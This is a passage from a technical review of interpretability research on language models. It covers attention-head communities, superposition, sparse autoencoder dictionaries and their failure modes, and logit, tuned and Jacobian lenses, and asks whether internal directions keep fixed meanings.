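The evidence for heads is better because it includes an ablation. Wang selected 1,051 unusually strong connections among the heads of GPT-2 small and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the linked heads into five communities. Each has 19 to 38 heads and spans at least eight of the twelve layers. The boundaries are loose, since the share of links within communities is only about 28 percentage points above chance.

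One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text. To test copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again, and measured the loss on each block. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Intact GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block, which is unpredictable, and 0.21 on the second. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages raised the loss on the second block to 11.76 and removed 94.7 percent of the benefit of copying. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9 percent.

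This community therefore includes most of what the model needs for copying. The loss on ordinary text also rose by 0.51 nats, so the heads are not used only for copying. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent of the benefit, and freezing only the other 25 removed 72.9 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because copying needs heads from both sets. Using only the weights, the clustering found heads that matter for copying but that the usual test for induction heads misses.

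The result is harder to interpret in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the equivalent community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, and freezing it removed 97.1 percent of the benefit. Freezing a random set matched by layer removed 90.5 percent, but that set unavoidably included 222 of the same heads. Freezing an equally large set from outside the community removed only 2.9 percent.

A community of heads is also not evidence of a private subspace, because the experiment silenced heads and left every direction of the stream available to other components. Many neurons feed the induction heads, far more than would write to a variable in a compiled program. In GPT-2 small, freezing the 100 neurons with the highest scores for feeding these heads removed less than 1 percent of the benefit. Freezing 1,000 removed 19.5 percent, while matched random sets removed about 0.1 percent.

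### Two directions that copying depends on

Wang then searched for directions in the stream that matter to the model as a whole. The method gives equal weight to each head's query, key, value and output matrices and to the embedding and unembedding matrices, and finds the orthogonal directions that they use most in total. From the top ten, Wang chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to tokens, since copying depends on tracking positions.

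Deleting those two directions at every layer removed 82 to 96 percent of the benefit of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3 percent. The table also shows the effect of deleting the two directions in which the activations vary most. Brackets show the increase in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Directions of greatest variance |
|---|---|---|
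| GPT-2 small | 92.3% (+1.6) | 87.4% (+7.0) |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% (+3.4) | 88.5% (+7.7) |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 86.6% (+3.4) |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% (+8.1) | 42.0% (+3.8) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% (+9.7) | 78.0% (+7.2) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 84.5% (+8.2) |

The losses on ordinary text undermine the claim that these directions are specifically for copying. An increase of 1.6 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a fifth of its former value, and the increase of 8.6 nats in Pythia-6.9B divides it by more than 5,000. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8 nats. The damaged Pythia models predict text roughly that badly, so they could hardly be expected to copy.

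The evidence for selectivity is stronger in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large. Deleting the two directions there changed the loss on the first random block by less than 0.3 nats but raised the loss on the repeated block from about 0.3 to more than 10. But in GPT-2 small, freezing the 30 heads removed slightly more copying while harming performance on ordinary text only a third as much.

In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of position information removed more copying than deleting Wang's pair (87.9 percent) and did less damage to predictions on ordinary text (+6.5 nats). In Pythia-6.9B, the pair also lies partly along outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with unusually large values, so deleting it may disrupt much more than position.

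The method selects from the directions that components share most widely, and the damage suggests that many functions rely on the same two dimensions, a dependency that a compiler would try to avoid. These results do not resemble a private slot for copying.

### Functional units that span several heads

All these comparisons treat the head as the unit that reads and writes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that choice. It studies a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model using adversarial parameter decomposition. Like singular value decomposition, this method splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one, but the pieces needn't be orthogonal and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions.

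Training pushes the decomposition to use as few pieces as possible on each input, and to keep the model's output nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including the most damaging combinations that an adversarial search finds. The second requirement makes it less likely that the decomposition works only when all the supposedly unused pieces are removed together.

In the second attention layer, no query or key piece belonged entirely to one head. One query piece and one key piece, both active on almost every token, together made several heads attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had strongly attended to them. Each piece reads a single direction of the stream, so several heads were using the same direction for the same purpose. A map with heads as its nodes would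 show this as overlap between heads, even if each function had its own direction.

The researchers then asked whether these heads copy the same information from recent tokens. They measured how much the subspaces the heads read their values from overlap with one another, and did the same for the subspaces the heads write to, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak. Reading from different subspaces might let the heads together retrieve more from a token than any one of them could alone.

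A second behaviour in the same layer, attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, gave a similar result. The heads that do this didn't read from very similar subspaces, but they wrote to somewhat more similar ones than random matrices would. This differs from the finding in GPT-2 small that heads with the same role tend to overlap, but the two measurements aren't directly comparable because the GPT-2 figure averages over queries, keys, values and outputs and weights every direction equally, regardless of how much the data vary along it.

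## How many features share the same dimensions?

Heads and neurons have to share the residual stream, but each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") could still have its own orthogonal direction. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the model would run out of orthogonal directions only if it represented more than 768 features.

The embedding matrix gives each of about 50,000 tokens its own vector in the same 768 dimensions. At most 768 of those vectors can be orthogonal, so others must overlap. This causes little interference because each position holds only one token. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models store most other features this way too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is still a hypothesis for large models. One reason is that neurons often respond to several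 unrelated features, which looks like superposition but can also happen when a model has enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

### When sharing pays

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze n features into d dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

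With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, the network gave the two most important features orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was 0 in 80 percent of cases, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

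Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. One reader computes ReLU(h) to get f₁, and another computes ReLU(−h) to get f₂. They are wrong only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². Each reader is then off by 1, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the network stored only f₁ and always output 0 for f₂, the expected squared error would be p. For p = 0.05, sharing gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature.

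The ReLU is essential here because a purely linear reader can account for at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore make a feature look poorly represented even when a neuron could read it almost perfectly.

### One feature among ten thousand

Suppose a stream with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 features along random unit vectors, and 50 of the features are active with value 1. A component that reads one feature with a dot product gets 1 if that feature is active and 0 if it isn't, plus interference from the other active features. Each of these adds a random amount with a variance of 1/1,000, so the total interference has a standard deviation of about √(50/1,000), or 0.22.

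Suppose the reader treats any value above 0.5 as active. An inactive feature causes a false alarm when the noise exceeds 2.24 standard deviations, which happens about 1.3 percent of the time. With 9,950 inactive features, this gives about 125 false alarms, more than twice the number of features that are really active.

Sparser activity greatly reduces false alarms. With 20 active features, the noise falls to 0.14 and there are about two false alarms; with 10, the noise falls to 0.1 and there are almost never any.

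Spreading the directions out evenly helps much less. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − d)/d on the total squared overlap among n directions in d dimensions. In this example the bound is 90,000 over about 100 million ordered pairs, so the average squared cosine is at least 0.0009. Random directions already achieve 0.001, so even the best arrangement would only reduce the noise from 0.224 to 0.212, leaving about 90 false alarms. Choosing which features overlap is more useful, because two features that never occur together can't interfere.

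A nonlinear reader can also remove noise. A neuron that subtracts 0.5 before applying a ReLU outputs exactly 0 for nearly 99 percent of the silent features, although it also shrinks the active ones. A more powerful reader would search for a small set of directions that add up to the whole vector. Shi and colleagues report that, with suitable directions, such a search can recover any k active features exactly in a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). A single linear map that works for every combination needs nearly k² dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these come to 265 and 2,500 dimensions in the example. A single neuron can't carry out the search because it applies only one linear read and one nonlinear function. A researcher studying the stream can, but first has to find the directions.

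### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions from a model's activations. An encoder turns a stream vector x into a long list of numbers f, most of them 0, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each column of W₂ is one entry in the dictionary, a direction that may correspond to a feature. Training on many stream vectors minimizes

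‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second favours using few entries. Researchers usually fix the length of each column at one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns, without using fewer entries. Some newer SAEs instead keep only the k largest entries of f (TopK) or learn a separate activation threshold for each entry (JumpReLU).

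Researchers usually report the average number of active entries and the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for. They also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real stream vector and measure how much worse its predictions get. Some express this as the share of performance retained, which depends on the baseline that counts as zero performance. Suppose the reconstruction raises a model's loss from 3.0 to 3.5. If the baseline replaces the stream vector with zeros and gives a loss of 12, the SAE retains 94 percent of performance. If the baseline uses an average vector instead and gives a loss of 6, the SAE retains 83 percent. Different studies use different baselines, so their percentages are often not comparable.

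### Dictionary sizes and what they miss

Many early dictionaries were already much larger than the stream. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares public dictionaries for several models. Two later releases cover Alibaba's Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) includes every layer of seven models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the dictionaries in the other release. Delisle and Tan (2026) trained smaller dictionaries on ten models for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and examined the dictionaries' errors closely.

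| Model | Source | Stream width | Entries | Entries per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Lan and colleagues | 512 | 32,768 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lan and colleagues | 2,304 | 16,384 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Lan and colleagues | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 |
| GPT-2 small | Shi and colleagues | 768 | 49,152 | 64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | He and colleagues | 2,048 | about 16,000 and 65,000 | 8 and 32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | *Qwen-Scope* | 5,120 | 81,920 | 16 |
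| Qwen3-30B-A3B | *Qwen-Scope* | 2,048 | 131,072 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Delisle and Tan | 8,192 | 32,768 | 4 |

Researchers choose the number of entries before training, so these ratios don't measure how many features the models have. It is more informative to ask how much a dictionary leaves out. In 2024, Anthropic trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to millions of entries, and each accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance. For Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fitted formula for the unexplained share as a function of the number of entries N:

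0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

The formula gives an unexplained share of 31 percent for a dictionary of 16,384 entries and 22 percent for one of a million. Extrapolating the formula suggests that about 19 percent would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became.

Some figures look much better than this, such as the 99.96 percent of variance explained by Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B. But in the layer they studied, a single direction contains 99.9 percent of the variance because a few activations are enormous. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else badly. Outside that direction, the same dictionaries left 33 percent of the variance unexplained. Across the models in this comparison, the unexplained share ranged from 12 to 33 percent.

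Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error outside that direction by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested. It also reduced the damage to model predictions by up to 44 percent.

Explained variance can also be a poor measure of how well a reconstruction preserves the model's performance. He et al. trained dictionaries on Qwen3-1.7B that explained a substantial share of the variance at nearly every layer. But the model performed much worse with the reconstructed stream in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers, and performance improved only gradually after that. Allowing more active dictionary entries barely changed the explained variance but generally preserved more of the model's performance.

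### Why entries aren't a count of features

An SAE's dictionary can have many more entries than the data has features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others (2025) with two clusters of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower training loss than the best two-entry dictionary over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

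The same researchers found this kind of splitting in GPT-2 small. In the name-completion task, information about which name comes first was spread over at least ten entries, each active on its own small set of prompts. Yet the interventions described earlier could largely control this information through a single direction.

The sparsity penalty can also merge features. Suppose a model stores "starts with S" along direction w₁ and "is the word *short*" along an orthogonal direction w₂, each with value 1. On the word "short", a dictionary with one entry per feature has two active entries and a penalty of 2. A single entry along w₁ + w₂, scaled to length one, can rebuild the same vector with a value of √2, about 1.41. The SAE therefore gets a lower penalty if it uses this entry and its "starts with S" entry is inactive on "short". Chanin and others found this in Gemma 2 2B, where an entry for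 words starting with S did not activate on "short".

This effect, called absorption, also distorts the angles between dictionary entries. The merged entry has a cosine of 0.71 with the "starts with S" entry, even though the model's two directions are orthogonal. Overlap between dictionary entries is therefore weak evidence that the model's directions overlap in the residual stream.

Some features need more than one direction. Language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, each in a two-dimensional subspace. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. Two coordinates are enough to describe every point, but the SAEs kept lowering their loss by adding entries, up to dozens, that each covered a short arc.

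When one very common feature behaved like this in a simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. The simulation may exaggerate the problem for real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more entries much sooner. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is typical.

In a similar example from a real model, Braun and others (2024) found that an ordinary SAE used 593 entries for one high-variance direction that had no effect on the model's output except at the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the output used two entries for it.

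If entries corresponded one-to-one with features, two SAEs trained on the same data should have the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30 percent of entries for Llama 3 8B recurred when training started from different random weights. Delisle and Tan counted two entries as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In five of their models, 47 to 63 percent of all entries had a match in another run, but only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important ones did.

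The dominant direction was again the cause, because each SAE had rebuilt it from a different set of entries. After Delisle and Tan removed that direction, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 entries recurred, so much of the instability among important entries was avoidable. But the rate for the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so many less important entries still depended on the training run.

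What counts as one unit also depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask and others (2025) trained a second SAE, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions, using about four entries for each, which suggests that many of the original entries are combinations of simpler ones.

The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, described in the previous section, gives a more stable count. Its runs yielded roughly 6,500 to 7,000 active pieces, even when one run was allowed eight times as many pieces as another. This count is therefore more likely to reflect a property of the model, but it covers pieces of the weights rather than features in the residual stream.

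### Interpretable entries from random weights

Another problem is that an SAE can find interpretable entries in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for both kinds of model had similar scores for reconstruction and for how well a short description predicts when an entry is active. This is probably because the random models still process real text, and an entry that responds to a particular word is easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing about that word.

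The directions in the dictionary may also matter less than they seem to. Korznikov and others (2026) applied SAEs to trained models, but froze some parts of the SAEs at their random starting values or barely let the directions change. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance, yet only three of the directions had a close match in the dictionary.

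These results are a serious problem for claims that rest on reconstruction or plausible descriptions, but SAEs do separate trained models from random ones on stricter tests. Karvonen and others (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that predicts chess moves, where the state of the board is known, and used the entries to reconstruct the board. The score was 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for a random one. Ordinary linear probes scored 0.98 on the trained model, so the SAEs missed some of the information about the board.

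### Causal tests

Interventions are a stronger reply because they test whether a direction affects what the model does. In the name-completion task, Makelov and others tried to reproduce the effect of a different prompt by editing a few dictionary entries. Trained dictionaries did this much better than one whose directions stayed frozen at random values. But on another editing benchmark, Korznikov's restricted SAEs did as well as fully trained ones (0.73 versus 0.72).

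Entries can also help control a model. The Qwen Team found an entry linked to Chinese text that was active when a model unexpectedly switched from English to Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese from the response. He et al. used entries to make models refuse requests. But as with patching, these results don't show that the model normally stores a separate variable along an entry's direction.

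Deleting a dictionary entry can also mislead because the damage may come from the dictionary itself rather than from the model's reliance on that feature. In GPT-2, deleting a single entry raised perplexity by as much as 17 percent. Delisle and Tan traced effects like this to several entries that jointly rebuild the dominant direction and whose components in other directions cancel out. Deleting one entry leaves the others' components uncancelled, which adds an error to the stream. In four models, deleting only the part of each top entry that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage.

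One causal experiment avoids SAEs. Gurnee and others (2026) calculated a direction for every token in the vocabulary, based on how changes in the stream affect the model's chance of producing that token. There are more of these directions than the stream has dimensions. The researchers then found the part of the stream's representation of a concept that a few of these directions could rebuild. Sixteen directions typically captured only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance. Yet when the researchers swapped this part for the corresponding part of another concept's representation, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when they swapped everything else.

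This is good evidence that a small share of the variance can account for most of an effect, and that a set of overlapping directions can describe it well. But the models were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

### Could overlapping features form orthogonal groups?

Single features can overlap even if larger groups of them don't. This happened in the toy models, where features often settled into small groups at right angles to one another. Each feature in a pair of opposite directions has half a dimension to itself, and each in a triangle has two thirds. Elhage and colleagues calculate this share as

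Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature that overlaps with no others has D = 1. Interference stays within a group, so a feature is affected by only a few others.

Which features share a group depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features. The features in each set were always active together. Their directions were nearly orthogonal within each set, and the overlap was between the two sets. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions.

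This suggests how a crowded stream could still resemble a program's memory. A variable has only one value at a time, so the representations of its possible values can overlap without interfering, but different variables have values at the same time, so their representations benefit from being orthogonal. Several results from earlier sections fit this pattern, including the overlapping position codes in the compressed Tracr model, the small subspace that GPT-2 uses for list positions, and the nearly orthogonal subspaces that small transformers gave to separate random processes.

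The evidence from dictionaries is less direct. Gerasimov and others (2026) found that many entries that changed between training runs still fell within the same low-dimensional subspaces. Lan and colleagues found that dictionaries for different language models arrange related entries, such as those for emotions, in similar ways. Both results suggest that groups of features can be more stable than individual entries, but neither study tested whether the groups are orthogonal. Michaud and colleagues assume that features lie in orthogonal subspaces, but they say this is a simplification that real features violate.

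Dividing the stream into orthogonal groups also wouldn't make it less crowded. If Qwen3-30B-A3B had 131,072 features in its 2,048 dimensions, there could be at most 128 groups of 16 dimensions, and each would contain 1,024 features on average. Only a few features in a group could be active at once without serious interference.

Individual features cannot all be orthogonal once they outnumber the dimensions, as the token embeddings already show. Separation can still hold for any two features, but not for all of them together, because at least one direction must be a linear combination of others. A compiled layout could still exist at the level of whole variables, with each variable in its own subspace and its values sharing the dimensions inside it. The toy models make this plausible, but the dictionary studies have not yet shown that language models do it.

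## Does a direction keep its meaning from layer to layer?

A dictionary trained on one layer describes the stream only at that depth. That would be enough for a compiled model. In the frac_prevs program, the first MLP layer writes is_x, and the same projection recovers it after every later layer. Training doesn't guarantee this, because later layers could read the variable along a different direction.

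Most of the evidence comes from lenses, methods that convert an intermediate state of the stream into scores for output tokens. Lenses differ in how they account for the layers they skip.

### Applying the output layer early

Let h be the stream at some intermediate depth, LN the final normalization step and U the unembedding matrix. The model's logits are then

logits = U · LN(h + all later updates)

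The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out the later updates:

logit lens = U · LN(h)

The logit lens comes close to testing whether one variable, the model's prediction of the next token, keeps a fixed location. The output layer scores each token along a particular direction, and the logit lens applies the same directions at an earlier layer. In GPT-2, the decoded predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer, so a partial prediction already lies along those directions before the final layer.

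The logit lens worked less well on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32, even when they kept the model's last layer as part of the lens. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top-ranked token was often the input token instead of a plausible next token.

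Failing to read a variable at some layer doesn't show that the variable has moved. In the frac_prevs model, the output layer reads the frac_prevs dimension, which is zero until the second attention layer. The logit lens would find nothing in that dimension before that layer, even though every variable stays where the compiler put it.

A direction can also stay the same while its meaning changes. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied lenses to Mamba, a recurrent language model that also has a residual stream, and found that the earliest layers decoded to the input tokens. Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the direction that means "the current token is Paris" at the start of the network means "the next token is Paris" at the end.

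The logit lens also favours some tokens whatever the input. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a dataset and comparing the lens's averages with the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, so the lens's average probability for a token the model commonly predicts was typically 16 to 32 times too low. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

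This bias can arise even if no variable moves to a different direction. If the later layers always add roughly the same vector, leaving them out removes roughly that vector from every state and biases the scores.

### Correcting each layer separately

To fix the bias, Belrose and colleagues added a learned constant b in place of the missing updates. They also added a learned matrix A, in case the stream used different directions at different depths:

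tuned lens = U · LN(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own A and b. Training keeps the model frozen and minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all tokens v

where p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's. The divergence is zero only when the two agree. Because the target is the model's own output and not the token that actually came next, the lens has no incentive to learn more about text than the model knows.

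The correction greatly reduced the bias and lowered perplexity at every layer. Paulo and colleagues later found the same advantage over the logit lens in the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV.

Belrose and colleagues also took the correction for one layer of Pythia-12B and applied it unchanged at others. Loss increased slightly at nearby layers and more at distant ones. This resembles the test of fixed location in the first section, where a probe trained at one depth has to work at another. The result suggests that the encoding changes slowly from layer to layer.

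They compared this with the similarity of the stream's covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates vary individually and together. To compare two layers, they treated each matrix as one long vector and took the cosine. Two outlier dimensions, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the raw comparison. Without them, the similarity fell smoothly as layers got further apart, a pattern called representational drift. Corrections transferred best between layers with similar covariance, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the increase in loss.

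A change in covariance is weak evidence that variables have moved. Suppose variable A varies along axis 1 with a variance of 1, and a later layer writes variable B along axis 2 with a variance of 4. The cosine between the two layers' covariance matrices is 1/√17, or about 0.24, even though A has not moved. Any compiled model that computes new variables would show this drift. The transfer test is more informative, because in a compiled model a reader from an early layer could still read the same variables at later layers. But its loss could also rise if later layers wrote new variables along the directions it reads.

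### When a correction predicts instead of reading

A tuned lens can make good guesses about an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose the inputs to frac_prevs are random strings of the letters x, a, b and c. After the first MLP layer, the stream holds is_x but not yet frac_prevs. At the fourth letter, frac_prevs averages 0.44 if that letter is an x and 0.19 if it isn't. Training would reward a lens for predicting these averages from is_x, even though the second attention layer, which does the counting, has not run yet.

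Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found this problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". From 38 percent of the way through the network, the tuned lens gave "red", and Mars ranked lower at best. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b alone. Because b is the same for every input, the improvement at those depths isn't evidence that the model encodes information differently there.

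Learned lenses on other models do use the input in early layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained such lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. After the first layer, the learned lens's top token matched the model's final prediction at about 28 to 33 percent of positions, compared with about 1 percent for the logit lens. Lombardo and colleagues infer that candidates for the next token are present in superposition from the earliest layers.

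But this early in the network, the stream contains little beyond the current token and perhaps some context. Some tokens are easy to guess from the one before, and a correction matrix can learn these pairings from the model's predictions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 dimensions, the matrix has about 2.4 million adjustable numbers at each layer. Some of the 28 to 33 percent may therefore come from pairings the lens learned.

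Lombardo and colleagues mainly wanted to know where the correction acts. They wrote it as the identity plus a second matrix, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that the second matrix changes most. They measured the principal angles between these directions in neighbouring layers. Similarity typically rose over the first 20 percent of the network, stayed nearly level for the next 59 percent and fell over the last 21 percent. In deeper models the middle phase was longer, while the other two grew little.

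The flat middle phase could reflect stable addresses, but the method tracks the directions that need the most correction. It would miss a variable already in its final place, which needs no correction. Comparing neighbouring layers can also miss a slow rotation that adds up over many layers. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the phases rests on correlations, not interventions.

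### A lens made from derivatives

Gurnee and colleagues avoid fitting a predictor. Their Jacobian lens calculates how a small change in the stream would affect its final state:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the stream at position t and the chosen depth, and h_final(t′) is the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix. Each entry is the change in one coordinate of the final stream per unit of change in one coordinate of the earlier stream. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts, and the lens is then

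Jacobian lens = U · LN(Jh)

Each row of UJ is the direction for one token. These are the directions in the concept-swapping experiment described in the previous section.

The lens allows different layers to use different bases. If the later layers only rotated the stream, J would equal that rotation, and applying J would line up the earlier state with the output layer. The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity. It assumes that all depths use the same basis, as Wang and Reid (2026) explain in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*.

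*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains why a derivative should give a better reading than a fitted map. A fitted map estimates the likely final state when the model is processing something about basketball, so its estimate includes associations that later layers have yet to compute. The derivative measures what would change if the basketball direction were slightly more active, and such a small change is less likely to trigger further computation.

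The results support this. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate concept the model had to compute. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six, and the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's output at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was generally worst. Perplexity, the main measure in the 2023 work, is therefore a poor guide to how well a lens reads what the stream currently holds.

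The Jacobian lens also did better in interventions. On prompts that required an intermediate step, deleting its directions changed the output about twice as much as deleting those of the other lenses. But a direction that is good for reading a concept may not be good for replacing it. Wang and Reid tested this mainly on Mamba models. Replacing Brazil with Mexico as the intermediate step in a question about a country's language should change the answer from Portuguese to Spanish, but such edits often made the models output the new concept itself.

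### Which depths hold content that a model can put into words

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through, it gave recognizable concepts, which often persisted across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, it gave the next token instead. For example, when the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next piece of the sentence.

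The early noise could mean that the lens fails at those depths, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at the same point without using the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. In early layers, the stream moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The encoding became more categorical with depth. This supports a real transition but doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing a model could put into words.

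The reviewer reports reproducing this work's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but is less convinced by some of the structural findings, including the division into depths, and suspects that some may not hold in other models.

The Jacobian lens can also be used to compare directions across depths. The logit lens uses the same direction for a token at every layer, so the angle between a token's Jacobian-lens and logit-lens directions shows how far the earlier layer's direction is from the one the output layer reads. About 38 percent of the way through Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine was near zero. It rose to about 0.7 by 58 percent and approached 1 in the last layers. This looks like strong evidence against fixed location, because even a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees.

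But a compiled model can produce the same angle, as the frac_prevs model does after its first MLP layer on random four-letter strings. Raising is_x by 1 at one letter raises the final value of the frac_prevs dimension at that letter and each later one, by 1/n at the nth letter of the string. The average is 0.4 over the ten pairs that match a changed letter with itself or a later letter. Raising the still unused frac_prevs dimension by 1 raises its final value by 1 at the same letter and leaves later letters unchanged, so the average is also 0.4. Effects that run through the attention weights cancel out over random strings.

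The Jacobian direction for frac_prevs therefore points halfway between is_x and frac_prevs. Its cosine with the direction the output layer reads is 0.71, although no variable moves. The lens direction includes every variable that affects the output, including those that later layers will use to compute it. A change in the lens direction can therefore mean that a variable has moved, or only that later layers still have some computation to do.

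Gurnee and colleagues also found three blocks of layers within which the angles between token directions stay similar from layer to layer. Rotating all the directions together would leave these angles unchanged, so the blocks are evidence that concepts keep their arrangement relative to one another, but not that each concept keeps the same direction.

### What an average derivative leaves out

Suppose that a small change along direction v raises the score for "yes" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the rest. The model uses v every time, but the average derivative is zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength of a direction in the lens is a product of three factors:

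‖Jv‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the effect of a small change along v. The other two factors, ρ_τ and ρ_c, range from 0 to 1. The first is high if the effect is similar at the current and later tokens, and the second is high if it is similar across contexts. The product doesn't include how much the stream varies along v, and Ostrow and colleagues proved that a direction the lens favours can account for almost any share of the variance.

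The researchers tested the theory on two-layer transformers with 128-dimensional streams, trained on data generated from three hidden variables. They varied one factor at a time, and the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order, with rare exceptions. These models are tiny, but the same paper shows that the average derivative also differs noticeably from individual derivatives in four open language models.

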